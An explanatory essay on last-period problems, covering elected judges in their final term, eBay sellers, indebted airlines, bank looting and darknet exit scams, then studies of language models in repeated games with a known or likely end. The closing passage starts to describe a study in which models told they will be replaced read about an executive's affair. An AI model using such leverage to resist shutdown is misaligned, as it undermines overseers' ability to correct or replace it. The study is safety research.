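Judges in their last term are also older than their colleagues and belong to an earlier generation, which may have thought differently about executions. Hall partly addressed this objection by separating judges over 60 who could still run from those who couldn't. When the competitive court was the only pressure on them, the older judges who could run again had the same 28 percent chance of voting to reverse as judges under 60. Age alone does not seem to change votes. But judges in their last term are on average older than other judges over 60, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of their generation from the effect of being in their last term.

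### Campaign donors

In *Free to Judge Revisited*, Kang and Shepherd followed the same judges from one term into the next, which removes differences between generations. They wanted to find out whether donations influence judges' votes or merely go to judges who already agree with the donors, a question Bronars and Lott had asked about members of Congress.

Earlier comparisons between different judges suggested that donations had a strong influence. In their 2023 book *Free to Judge*, Kang and Shepherd found that campaign money had between a half and two-thirds less influence on lame ducks than on other elected judges. The American Constitution Society's *Partisan Justice* reports a similar result from more than 2,500 votes in election disputes between 2005 and 2014. The more money judges received from their own party, the more they favoured it, but this influence largely disappeared among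 lame ducks.

For the new study, Kang and Shepherd identified 31 elected judges in eight states who reached the retirement age between 2000 and 2023. They collected the votes these judges cast during their last two terms in almost 6,900 cases between a business and either an individual or a government body. On average, businesses had supplied 31 percent of these judges' campaign money. When that share was ten percentage points higher, the chance of a vote for the business was 5.4 points higher while the judge could still run again, and 4.6 points higher in the last term.

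The link between money and votes was about 15 percent weaker in judges' last term. Kang and Shepherd treat this as confirmation of their book, and both results do point in the same direction. But the book found a larger gap, and much of it probably came from differences between judges, since the same judges' votes change so little in their last term. The two studies also cover different years and cases. Most of the link remains when judges have no further campaign to pay for, which suggests that donors mainly back judges who share their views, as donors to members of Congress also seem to do.

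The 15 percent may be too low for the cases donors care about most. Many disputes involving a company matter to nobody else in business, and including them makes any influence of money harder to see.

Judges were also older in their last term, so ageing could have caused the fall in donors' influence. But ageing would presumably weaken that influence gradually, and Kang and Shepherd found that it stayed at about the same lower level throughout the term. A single drop fits better with judges becoming ineligible for re-election.

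### What judges say about their last term

In *Boxed In*, Timmer and Thorn describe confidential interviews with 37 sitting and seven former state supreme court justices, conducted by Timmer, a justice in Arizona. Almost all who were retired or in their last term said their worries had ended with their final election or reappointment. One "heaved a sigh of relief", and another said it was now easier to decide high-profile cases. A justice in his last term recalled a colleague in the same position saying that "we both have a free shot to do what we want to."

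Most of the justices nevertheless denied that the prospect of losing their seats affected how judges vote. None admitted to ever voting to appease the public, though many believed others had. One said almost everyone was "in denial" about it.

These denials may be sincere and still mistaken. A federal judge who had moved from a state court told Timmer that he felt relieved after the move and only then realised he had felt constrained. If judges can be under pressure without noticing it, they are not well placed to report its effect on their votes. Timmer's position probably helped her get frank answers, but it may also have made colleagues reluctant to admit to something they all regard as a serious failing.

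Some justices described effects that a study of votes would miss. A few said they had seen concerns about re-election affect whether a court agreed to hear a case. Others remembered courts delaying a controversial decision until after an election, and one said that a colleague's opinions in death penalty cases became "more rabid" as an election approached.

In a 1983 interview, a Louisiana justice told Hall that he abhorred the death penalty but did not dissent when his court upheld a death sentence, because he believed his voters would punish him if he did. According to Timmer and Thorn, in one term he dissented in favour of defendants in 3.3 percent of death penalty cases and 26 percent of other criminal cases.

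### Whether judges should answer to voters

If the law required a new trial and the Louisiana justice voted for an execution to keep his seat, he would have done the job better in a last term, because the prospect of another term gave him a reason to do it badly. Many critics of judicial elections see all such pressure this way, and Kang and Shepherd would remove it by giving judges a single long term. Their proposal rules out reappointment from the start, whereas a remedy for the ordinary last-period problem would extend the time over which an expert's reputation matters.

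Other people think judges should feel some of this pressure. Hall points out that the death penalty is itself law, and that a judge who doesn't face voters may reverse a sentence because he dislikes it rather than because the trial court made a mistake. Several elected justices in the interviews made a similar argument. Some thought federal judges, who have life tenure, had become out of touch or felt able to do as they pleased. One said running for office had made him more aware of the community's concerns and improved how he wrote his opinions, though it didn't change his decisions.

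The voting studies can't settle the disagreement about what judges do once the pressure is gone, because they show that votes change but not whether they come closer to the law. A judge with "a free shot" could use it to apply an unpopular rule or to ignore a popular one. Telling which would require assessing the legal merits of each case separately from the judge's vote, which Hall says her statistics don't allow.

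The case for accountability also depends on who applies the pressure. Voters at least have a democratic claim to influence the judges they elect. Favouring a donor is harder to defend. Surveys cited by Kang and Shepherd suggest that Americans want elected judges to follow the law strictly rather than serve political interests. Shepherd argues that favouring a governor or legislature is even worse, because courts are supposed to keep the other branches of government within the law. A last term therefore most clearly improves judging when it frees judges from donors or from the government they have to judge.

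### Courts that introduced a retirement age

These studies deal with how judges vote, but theories of reputation also predict that people will work less hard as they near the end of their careers. Ash and MacLeod (2020), in *Mandatory Retirement for Judges Improved Performance on U.S. State Supreme Courts*, studied courts' output before and after states introduced a retirement age. Fourteen states did so between 1947 and 1994, the period studied. Judges in those states could previously stay as long as they kept winning new terms, but the change gave each of them a known end date.

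Ash and MacLeod counted how often later judges cited a court's opinions with approval, which depends on how many opinions the court writes and how useful other judges find them. They compared the eight years before each reform with the eight years after, adjusting for changes in other states over the same period. Citations rose by roughly a quarter. Courts wrote more opinions, and each opinion also seems to have been cited more often, though this is less certain.

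Citations measure influence rather than correctness, and states didn't time the reforms at random. But citations in the reforming states had not been rising or falling unusually before the reforms, and citations from other states, whose courts have no duty to follow the decisions, also increased.

The obvious explanation is that younger judges replaced older ones. Judges were three or four years younger on average after the reforms, and citations fall by about 1 percent for each year of a judge's age, which would explain a rise of only about 4 percent. With figures that fit the oldest judges better, a drop of five years in age and a decline of 1.6 percent a year, the answer is 8 percent. That is still a third of the estimated rise, although the lowest plausible value for the rise, about 10 percent, is not much higher. Ash and MacLeod considered several other explanations:

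- **Different cases.** The total number of cases did not change. The share of criminal cases rose slightly, but the courts did not take on cases of a kind that usually attracts more citations.
- **Better recruits.** Judges who joined after a reform did no better than colleagues on the same court who had joined before it.
- **Keeping the best.** In many states the chief justice can invite retired judges back to hear some cases. Judges with more citations tended to stay longer, and this tendency was stronger where there was a retirement age.
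- **Effects on colleagues.** Judges who served both before and after the reform attracted more citations afterwards. This increase was between a half and two-thirds as large as the rise for the whole court.

The remaining judges wrote more once the oldest had left, which suggests that very old judges had been slowing down the others. Younger colleagues may have spent time helping them. Courts also tend to divide opinions equally among their members, so the slowest judge may have limited how many the others wrote.

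The reform gave the remaining judges a retirement date they had not had before, and Ash and MacLeod note that such a date might discourage people from improving their skills. Yet these judges produced more, which does not fit easily with a theory that predicts less effort near a known end. If the date reduced their effort, the loss was smaller than the gain from their older colleagues' departure. The study does not measure the last term separately, so some judges may still have worked less in their final years.

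The theory predicts at most a small loss, however, because state supreme court judges have little reputation rent to lose. All the judges on a court earn the same whatever the quality of their work, few can expect a promotion, and their jobs are fairly secure. Their reasons for working hard in mid-career, perhaps professional pride or the respect of other judges, need not disappear as retirement approaches. In an earlier study, Ash and MacLeod found that judges with a lighter workload used the extra time to write opinions that attracted more citations.

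The chance of being invited back may also give judges a reason to keep working well, as the prospect of a board seat does for a retiring chief executive, but it probably isn't what raised output. Ash and MacLeod found no difference in the effect of the reforms between states with a formal system for bringing judges back and states without one. Their result is a poor guide to how a retirement date would affect an expert who works hard mainly to win the next client.

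## Sellers and firms about to close

Someone who sells laptops online depends on the next customer far more than a state supreme court judge does, and has no retirement age or term limit. A firm can outlive its founders, or it can close at any time because its owners choose to stop, its creditors push it into bankruptcy, or the people running it take the customers' money and disappear. Customers often find out only afterwards. Because they can't identify the last period in advance, good conduct needn't unravel in earlier years, but customers also keep trusting the firm when it is no longer trustworthy.

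Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, applied much the same condition for honesty to firms as the adviser faces. A firm stays honest only if the extra profits it expects from being trusted are worth more today than the one-off gain from selling shoddy goods at the price of good ones. A firm that is certain to close and can't sell its name has no such profits to expect.

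### A bad rating on eBay

On the auction site eBay, a researcher can see nearly everything a new buyer knows about a seller. In the early 2000s, buyers and sellers could rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after each sale, and anyone could read the ratings. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, used these ratings to follow individual sellers over their careers.

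A draft of the study, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), covers 819 sellers who, between October 2002 and March 2003, offered one of four standard items: a gold coin, a set of silver coins, an IBM laptop or a Beanie Baby toy bear. According to the FBI, laptops and Beanie Babies attracted the most complaints about online auction fraud. eBay deleted its sales records after a short time but kept the ratings, so the researchers used the number of ratings to estimate sales. Buyers left a rating after about 41 percent of sales, and sellers with good and bad records were about equally likely to receive one.

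Negative ratings were rare; the median seller had 397 positive ratings and one negative. In the published version, a seller's weekly sales went from growing by 5 percent to shrinking by 8 percent after the first negative rating. Further negative ratings arrived about 25 percent faster than the first but had much less effect on sales.

The first bad rating may not have caused the fall in sales. A seller who was losing interest might have both neglected buyers and listed fewer items. To check this, Cabral and Hortaçsu looked at 41 sellers whose first negative rating was a mistake, with the buyer choosing "negative" but writing something like "Good transaction". Such a rating can't be the result of neglect, yet these sellers' weekly sales growth fell from about 14 percent to minus 12 percent. The sample is too small to give a precise figure, but it is good evidence that ratings themselves affect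 sales, either because buyers stay away or because sellers expect them to and list less.

Later complaints could have arrived faster because sellers got worse or because buyers became more willing to complain. The researchers found little sign that buyers had changed. First and second complaints were about much the same things, and a student who compared pairs of them without knowing which came first judged the second to be nastier in 51 percent of cases. The researchers concluded that sellers had probably begun putting in less effort.

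Their model explains why a seller might do this without any plan to leave. Suppose that buyers think 80 percent of sellers are good and never disappoint anyone. Bad sellers satisfy 90 percent of buyers if they make an effort and 60 percent if they don't. As long as a seller has a perfect record, buyers expect satisfaction with a probability of at least

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98,

so they will pay up to 98 percent of what a certain success would be worth to them. One negative rating reveals that the seller is bad. Buyers then expect no effort and will pay only 60 percent, and the seller has little reason left to make any. For suitable costs and discount factors, a bad seller therefore works hard until the first negative rating and then stops. The business may continue for years, but the seller has already lost the rent that made effort worthwhile.

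### Leaving after bad ratings, or bad ratings after deciding to leave

In January 2004, the researchers checked which of the 819 sellers were still in business. In the previous 45 days, 152 had made no transactions, and another 104 account names were no longer valid, together 31 percent of the sample. Among departed sellers whose final sales the researchers could still see, 4.4 percent of the last 25 ratings were negative or neutral, compared with 1.6 percent over their whole careers. One seller with 22,755 positive ratings received 11 negative ones in her last 25 sales, after 54 in all her previous sales.

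The average increase is small in absolute terms, from about 0.4 bad ratings in 25 sales to about 1.1. The comparison covers at most 152 sellers, so about ten who behaved like the woman with 11 complaints would be enough to produce the whole difference. It is therefore possible that most sellers left without changing their behaviour and a few cheated heavily.

It is also unclear whether the decision to leave or the bad ratings came first. In a last-period problem, a seller who already plans to leave may stop packing things properly, or may take payment for goods and never send them. But a seller might also fall ill or lose a reliable supplier, receive several complaints and then quit because they have few buyers left.

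Suppose that every seller gets complaints on 2 percent of sales through bad luck, and quits as soon as three of the last 25 buyers have complained. Complaints would then make up 12 percent of every departing seller's last 25 ratings, six times the normal rate, even though no seller had behaved differently. We would therefore expect complaints to rise before exit whether sellers behave worse because they plan to leave or leave because of the complaints.

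Cabral and Hortaçsu acknowledge that their data can't separate the two explanations. They mention anecdotal evidence that many of the sellers who cheated and left did so deliberately. But their finding about mistaken ratings also makes the innocent explanation more plausible, because it shows that a bad rating can damage a business even when the seller has done nothing wrong.

The ratings may also misstate what departing sellers did. The comparison leaves out the invalid accounts, which may include some of the worst frauds. On the other hand, sellers answered about 40 percent of negative ratings with a negative rating of the buyer. A seller who has vanished won't retaliate, so buyers may report more of their bad experiences at the end.

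A change eBay made in May 2008 provides a better test of how sellers respond when complaining becomes easier. From then on, sellers could give buyers only a positive rating or none, so buyers no longer had to fear retaliation. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed about 15,000 eBay users from July 2006 to July 2009. They measured sellers' conduct with separate, anonymous one-to-five-star ratings, which eBay had introduced a year before the change and did not alter.

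The average score rose from 4.71 to 4.76 after the change. That is a small increase on a five-star scale, but almost all sellers scored close to five, so it was enough to move a seller from roughly the 40th to the 60th percentile of the earlier scores. Sellers who had been below the median improved by 0.09 points and those above it by 0.03. These figures compare each seller with their own earlier scores, so the departure of bad sellers can't explain the improvement. The figures show an incentive effect among sellers who still had a future on the site.

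Klein and colleagues found no significant increase in the number of sellers who left after bad ratings became easier to give, even among poorly rated sellers. If bad ratings readily drove sellers out, more should have left. By May 2009, 33 percent of sellers with below-median scores had left, compared with 18 percent of the others, but the low-scoring sellers had already been leaving faster before the change.

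This result makes it somewhat less likely that complaints alone explain most exits, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule that explanation out. About 1.2 percent of sellers left each month before the change, and the data are compatible with a later increase of up to 0.4 percentage points. The study also leaves out sellers with too few ratings to have a published score, which probably excludes many accounts opened for a quick fraud.

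The study also doesn't show how sellers behave once they have decided to leave, because easier complaints don't threaten sellers who will be gone before the complaints can hurt them. To study that, researchers would need a case where sellers were forced to stop, such as a site unexpectedly banning a whole category of goods with a month's notice. If complaints rose during that month compared with similar categories, the approaching end would be a much more convincing explanation.

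### Debt and the quality of airline service

A heavily indebted firm may behave as if its end were near even if nobody wants to close it. Maksimovic and Titman (1991), in *Financial Policy and Reputation for Product Quality*, explain how debt can weaken a firm's incentive to protect its reputation. If the firm fails, its creditors get whatever its reputation is still worth, so the owners benefit from future profits only if the firm survives. Cutting quality also frees up cash immediately, which the firm may need to make its next debt payment.

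The adviser in the earlier example had barely enough reason to stay honest when the chance of closing was 10 percent each year. If debt raises that chance to 30 percent every year, the future rents are worth only 17, compared with the 40 that cheating brings in. The adviser now gains more by cheating, despite not having chosen to leave and perhaps hoping to continue for decades.

Airlines are useful for studying this effect because passengers notice delays and lost bags, and airlines often get into financial trouble without closing. Phillips and Sertsios (2013) studied mishandled baggage, punctuality and prices in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* They distinguished airlines that were struggling to pay their debts from those that had filed for bankruptcy. They also tried to account for the possibility that poor service had caused the financial trouble,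 the same reverse-causation problem as in the eBay data.

Service got worse when airlines were in distress, as the theory predicts, but it was better in bankruptcy than in distress. This makes sense if bankruptcy isn't the last period. An American airline that files for Chapter 11 bankruptcy can keep flying while it renegotiates its debts, and it doesn't have to pay most of its old creditors in the meantime. That reduces the pressure to save cash by cutting service, and the airline needs to keep its passengers to survive. Another possible reason is that a bankrupt airline may fly fewer routes, which would make it easier to run them on time.

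Customers expect bankruptcy to make a firm worse. *Consumer Choice and Corporate Bankruptcy* (Antill and Hunter, 2023) reports randomized experiments in which learning of a firm's Chapter 11 filing reduced what people would pay for its products by 18 to 35 percent, depending on the industry. People worried that the firm would close and that quality would fall while it reorganized.

Such fears can be self-fulfilling. Suppose a firm spends 85 on making a product properly and sells it for 100. If customers hear of the bankruptcy and the price has to fall by 18 percent, to 82, the firm loses 3 on every item it makes properly. It then has to cut costs even if its managers would like to protect its name. Unravelling can start this way in a business that could have survived. The airline results suggest that it isn't inevitable, since service recovered somewhat after firms publicly declared bankruptcy.

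### When owners gain by ruining their own bank

*Looting* (Akerlof and Romer, 1993) describes cases in which owners do better by making sure their firm fails than by trying to save it. Its main example is the American savings banks of the 1980s, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. The government insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to worry about what a bank did with their money.

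Let V be the value of the owners' stake if they run the bank properly, and M the most they can pay themselves before it fails. Ignoring punishment, they gain by looting if

M > V.

The adviser's honesty condition also applies to bank owners, with their stake in place of the future rents. Owners with a large stake lose a lot if the bank collapses, but those whose bank is nearly insolvent have almost nothing to lose. If the accounts overstate its profits, they may be able to take out far more than their stake is worth.

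Here is a simplified example. A bank has assets worth $100 million and deposits of $99 million, so the owners' stake is worth $1 million. They then make a bad loan:

1. The bank lends $20 million to a property developer whose half-finished building will be worth only $10 million.
2. The developer immediately uses $4 million of the loan to pay the bank's fees and the first year's interest.
3. The bank reports the $4 million as profit, and the owners pay themselves a dividend of $3 million.
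4. The developer defaults, and the bank recovers $10 million by selling the building.

The bank has now lost $6 million on the loan and paid out $3 million, which leaves assets of $91 million to cover deposits of $99 million. The government pays the missing $8 million. The owners have $3 million instead of a stake worth $1 million, so their $2 million gain has cost the government $8 million.

A more familiar explanation for reckless lending by failing banks is that the owners are gambling. If the loan pays off, the bank is saved, and if it doesn't, the insurer bears most of the loss. Unlike a gambler, a looter can profit from a loan that is certain to fail, as long as the books show a profit first. Akerlof and Romer argue that this is why some savings banks showed so little interest in whether borrowers could repay. Their historical evidence makes looting a convincing explanation for some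 of these failures, but it can't show how many owners looted deliberately and how many were incompetent or unlucky.

A bank that makes bad loans at high interest can report excellent profits until the loans fail, so it may look healthiest shortly before it collapses. Customers therefore can't avoid looted banks just by avoiding those that seem short of money.

### Markets that disappear with the money

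On illegal online drug markets, an operator who wants to disappear has little reason to fear that customers will go to the police or sue. Buyers usually pay in a digital currency such as bitcoin. The operator holds the payment in escrow until the buyer confirms delivery or the operator settles a dispute. This makes it harder for sellers to cheat, but it gives the operator control of a large amount of other people's money.

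*The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2019) covers more than 1.5 million sales. Only a small share received bad ratings. As on eBay, bad ratings were followed by lower sales and made sellers more likely to leave. Reputation and escrow therefore seem to have worked fairly well, even though neither buyers nor sellers could go to court.

The markets' safeguards did not prevent the operators themselves from stealing. The study looked at the closure of three large markets. Police shut down Silk Road in 2013 and Silk Road 2.0 in 2014, but the operators of Evolution, then the largest market, closed it in 2015 and kept the money they were holding. These three cases are too few and too prominent to show how often operators do this.

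Suppose that a market's customers spend $1 million a week, the operator takes a 4 percent commission, and each payment stays in escrow for two weeks. The operator earns $40,000 a week and holds $2 million at any time, so stealing the escrowed money would bring in as much as 50 weeks of commissions. If there is more than about a 2 percent chance each week that the police will close the market, stealing is worth more on average than continuing, even for an operator who values future income as much as present income.

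An operator who expects sales to grow is less tempted to steal the money in escrow, because they can take only what is there today but would lose the commission on future sales. Past growth doesn't remove the temptation, because doubling sales doubles both the commission and the money in escrow. The risk is probably greatest when the operator privately concludes that sales have peaked, which customers may have no way of knowing.

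Bhaskar and colleagues found no evidence that the police closures or the theft at Evolution deterred people from trading on online drug markets. Other markets quickly took over the business, and total trade kept growing. Buyers may have regarded an occasional loss as a cost of using these markets, much as shops accept some shoplifting. This helped honest operators, but it also meant that a dishonest one could steal without scaring customers away from online drug markets, where he might later reopen under another name.

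### Escrow, bonds and insurance

Escrow removes most of a seller's gain from cheating by delaying payment until the goods arrive. eBay offered an escrow service for valuable items, but Cabral and Hortaçsu report that people used it for only a small fraction of sales. Somebody has to hold the money and decide who is telling the truth when a buyer says the parcel was empty. A licensed escrow company can do this because courts and regulators can punish it for stealing. The operator of an illegal market faces no such check, so escrow there moves the last-period problem from thousands of small sellers to one person with much more to steal.

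Bitcoin users can reduce this risk by locking a payment so that any two of the buyer, the seller and the operator must approve its release. The operator then can't take the money alone, but could still side with a dishonest seller and share the proceeds. There is also no technical way to check whether the parcel was empty.

A bond is money that a seller deposits in advance and loses if caught cheating. As with deferred pay, the expected loss has to be at least as large as the gain from cheating. A seller planning to disappear can gain from every unfilled order at once. Someone with 200 unfilled orders at $50 each can leave with $10,000, so a $500 bond would do little to stop them even if detection were certain. Many honest small sellers can't afford a $10,000 bond. The holder of the bond must also keep it after the seller closes, until the last customer has had time to complain.

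Rules that require a bank's owners to keep enough of their own money in it have a similar effect, because they raise V, the stake that looters would lose. But the regulator has to measure that stake correctly. If the accounts count doubtful loans at full value, the owners may appear to have a large stake when their real stake is close to zero.

Insurance protects customers after a firm has failed, but does not by itself make the owners behave better. It can even make the problem worse, because insured customers have less reason to check the firm. The insurer therefore has to do this checking, and must be able to stop payments to the owners or close the firm while the owners still have something to lose. In the savings bank example, an inspector who valued the building at $10 million before the dividend was paid could have saved the government $3 million, and one who stopped the loan could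 have saved all $8 million.

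## Language models told that the end is near

Customers of a failing firm often learn too late that it was about to close. But researchers who experiment on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can decide exactly what a model is told about the end, because they write the text it responds to. They can run the same game hundreds of times and change only the sentence about how long it lasts. Unlike human subjects, the model doesn't tire, age or learn from practice during the experiment, because it normally keeps no memory of earlier games.

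A language model can't spend the points it wins in these experiments, and it has no career in which a good reputation could earn it more. If it defects in the last round, this is because training has led it to play like someone who cares about points. The experiments therefore measure tendencies that come from training rather than a response to lost income. These tendencies matter because firms have begun to let models negotiate and buy things for people, and many of those dealings also have a last round.

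### Ten rounds with a known end

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Ten of the 38 games measured cooperation. Four of these were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, including one with the same payoffs as the earlier human example. The prompt gave the payoffs, the total number of rounds, the current round and both players' previous moves. The options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that the word "cooperate" could not influence the choice.

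The results cover 7,668 ten-round sequences. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated. Anthropic makes the Claude models, Google the Gemini models and OpenAI the GPT models.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
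| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 33 of 61 sequences in round nine and in none in round ten, the last round. GPT-4.1 cooperated in 32 of 68 sequences in round nine and in one in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round, so its cooperation had little room to fall. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 41 of 72 sequences (57 percent) in the last round. People usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round, according to Affonso, and the experienced players described earlier cooperated even less.

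The fall from 100 to 57 percent in Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation was probably a response to its opponents' defections rather than an end-game effect. The largest models in the study played only against fixed strategies, some of which defect often. Over the whole game, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent of the time after its opponent had defected. If it kept to those rates in round ten, and 59 percent of its opponents had just cooperated, it would have cooperated in 57 percent of sequences. It may therefore have reciprocated in the last round as it would have if the game were going to continue. Its last-round cooperation rate with opponents who were still cooperating may have been much higher than 57 percent.

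Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to the selfish player in Kreps and colleagues' theory, who builds a reputation for cooperating and exploits it at the end. Their play can also be described more simply as the best response to tit-for-tat. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates for nine rounds and then defects earns 32 points against that strategy, which is the maximum, while one who cooperates throughout earns 30. The models weren't told that their opponents followed fixed rules, but a few rounds of play would have suggested it.

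These patterns can differ between versions of the same company's models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation fell by almost half in the last round, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, showed no change. Overall cooperation varied even more between versions. Among Google's small, fast models, it rose from 8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, while among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50 percent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

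The study's largest models played each combination of game and opponent only once, so Claude Opus 4.6's last-round result has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That margin is far too small to explain the difference between 57 percent and zero. Comparisons with the smaller models are less reliable, because those models also played each other and so met more defectors. Claude Haiku 4.5's opponents defected in half of all rounds, compared with 28 percent for Claude Opus 4.6's. Facing more defection would lower the cooperation rate of any model that reciprocates.

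Pooling ten games is a more serious problem. In one of them, players take what they like from a shared resource, and everyone gets nothing if they take too much in total. Holding back in the last round can therefore be pure self-interest. Some of the recorded last-round cooperation may have required no sacrifice from the model, so figures for the prisoner's dilemma alone would better measure what a model does when it can gain by defecting.

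### A settled disposition or a missing step of reasoning

Affonso suggests that the most cooperative Claude models value cooperation in itself, since their written explanations mention fairness and mutual benefit even in the final round. But the study can't rule out that these models simply fail to reason backward from the final round when deciding whether to cooperate. If so, the next version or a slightly different prompt could supply that reasoning and end the cooperation, whereas models that value cooperation might keep cooperating even as their reasoning improves.

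The models' explanations are weak evidence of why they chose as they did, because a model that has learned to write about fairness may do so whatever determines its choice. In the same study, models differed much less in games of strategic reasoning than in games of cooperation, which makes a general inability to reason ahead less likely. But this result doesn't show that a model reasons ahead when deciding whether to cooperate.

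*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) gives evidence that a model can cooperate to the end without taking the last round into account. Teo had Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) play a public goods game in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and could put some into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so contributing one cost the contributor a net 0.6 and gave the others 1.2 in total.

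In the human data that Teo used for comparison, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round. The models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. When Teo gave the game only a stated chance of continuing, instead of a known final round, the instruction-trained version of the 32-billion-parameter model contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more. The smaller models contributed about the same in both cases.

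The large model therefore responded to whether the game had a fixed end. But when told in the prompt that it had reached the last round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one of the settings for how random its answers were. According to Teo, the model had learned to associate open-ended games with more cooperation, without working out what the final round implies. If so, its last-round cooperation is not evidence of whether it would resist a temptation it had recognised.

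This is a working draft about one family of older models, so we can't use it to determine what Claude was doing. Teo suggests that backward reasoning may appear only in models larger than these. But size can't be the full explanation, because on Teo's account the leading models in Affonso's study were all larger, and only some defected in the last round.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking the model, before it plays, which choice earns the most points in the last round. If the model answered correctly and still cooperated, it would not have missed that step. They could also use the method from Tilburg and ask for two last-round choices, one if the partner cooperates and one if the partner defects. Averaging only the choices for a cooperating partner would remove the effect of hostile opponents.

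Some models reason about the remaining rounds. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for a shared resource or choose how much to produce in a market. When prompted to maximise its own profit in the current round and ignore later ones, each model played selfishly. When given a prompt explaining how restraint could benefit everyone over ten rounds, the models cooperated, but in their written reasoning they counted the rounds left and gave other players' profits less weight as the end approached.

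Yao and colleagues summarised this in a formula. In a ten-round game in which nobody stops cooperating, the weight on other players' profits falls from nine tenths in round two to half in round six and one tenth in round ten. This decline is more gradual than Gemini 3 Pro's sudden drop. But the researchers built the formula from what the models wrote and fitted it to the models' moves, so it describes these experiments and does not test a prediction about new ones. The prompt had also explained the benefits of cooperating and told the models to punish anyone who exploited them.

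A small change in wording may alter a model's time horizon. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared small, freely available models and found that those trained to reason at length before answering tended to favour immediate gains. A brief reminder to maximise the total over all rounds made several of them more willing to return cooperation. A firm that uses such a model to buy from suppliers might therefore change how the model treats them by rewriting its instructions.

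### When the end is only likely

In most business relationships, nobody announces the last round, but both sides may know that the end is probably close. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) told models how likely a repeated prisoner's dilemma was to end after each round. The models played in seven tournaments against each other and against fixed strategies. After each stage, more successful players increased in number and less successful ones could disappear.

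With the payoffs used, a selfish player facing a grim-trigger opponent has reason to cooperate if the chance of the game ending after each round is 10 or 25 percent, but not if it is 75 percent. The cooperation rates of the two newer models in the main tournaments are below.

| Chance of stopping after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o Mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% |
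| 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini and GPT-4o Mini behaved much alike in games with a 10 percent stopping chance. When the game was likely to end soon, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated more. GPT-4o Mini was eliminated as a result, and by the fourth stage only Gemini and one other strategy remained. A model's behavior when the game is likely to continue is therefore a poor guide for a partner who expects the relationship to end soon.

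The models also wrote a short explanation of each move, nearly 32,000 in all. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of these explanations, and about three quarters of that sample mentioned the time horizon in some way. When the stopping chance was 75 percent, 146 of Gemini's 148 classified explanations mentioned the horizon, compared with only three of GPT-4o Mini's ten, although ten is too few to conclude much from. In one explanation, GPT-4o Mini noted the 75 percent chance that the game would end and then said it would cooperate because this could build trust.

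The researchers argue that this reasoning affected the models' choices. The games with a 25 percent stopping chance offer some support. In those games, the Gemini models cooperated in 62.5 percent of sampled moves when their explanation mentioned the horizon and in 82 percent when it didn't. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 82 and 78 percent. But a model might mention the horizon because it is already about to defect. The change in Gemini's behaviour is much better evidence, because the researchers set the stopping chance.

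### An end that the players had never heard of

One apparent result about known ends turned out to be an error. Researchers had seven models play a 15-round prisoner's dilemma against each other and compared their cooperation with what theory predicts when players know which round is the last. In a corrected version, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) withdrew that comparison because the prompt had given the number of the current round but not the total. The unravelling argument requires a known end, so the models' steady cooperation didn't contradict the theory.

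The audit also found that the recorded decline in cooperation came mostly from the software. The researchers had limited the length of each answer, and a model called Kimi K2 Thinking often reached the limit during its hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program recorded these empty answers as defections, which happened in 1,498 of the model's 1,920 moves. Among genuine answers, cooperation fell from 94.5 percent in the first two rounds to 89.5 percent in the last five, while the faulty records showed it falling to 76 percent.

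When a human subject doesn't answer, the gap is visible in the data, but here a model's missing answer looked the same as a betrayal. Other studies may not contain the same error. Affonso, for example, stated the number of rounds in every prompt and excluded answers that the program could not read. Because such errors are possible, a reported end-game effect deserves more trust when the researchers have checked what each model was told and whether it made the choices recorded for it.

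### Models told that they will be replaced

The end of a ten-round game ends only one relationship, and the model is still used elsewhere. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied a more drastic ending by telling 16 models from several developers that the firm using them was about to replace them. In the best-known scenario, the model handles email for an invented company and has been told to pursue a goal such as strengthening American industry. It reads that an executive will shut it down that afternoon and install another model. Other messages reveal that the executive is having an affair.

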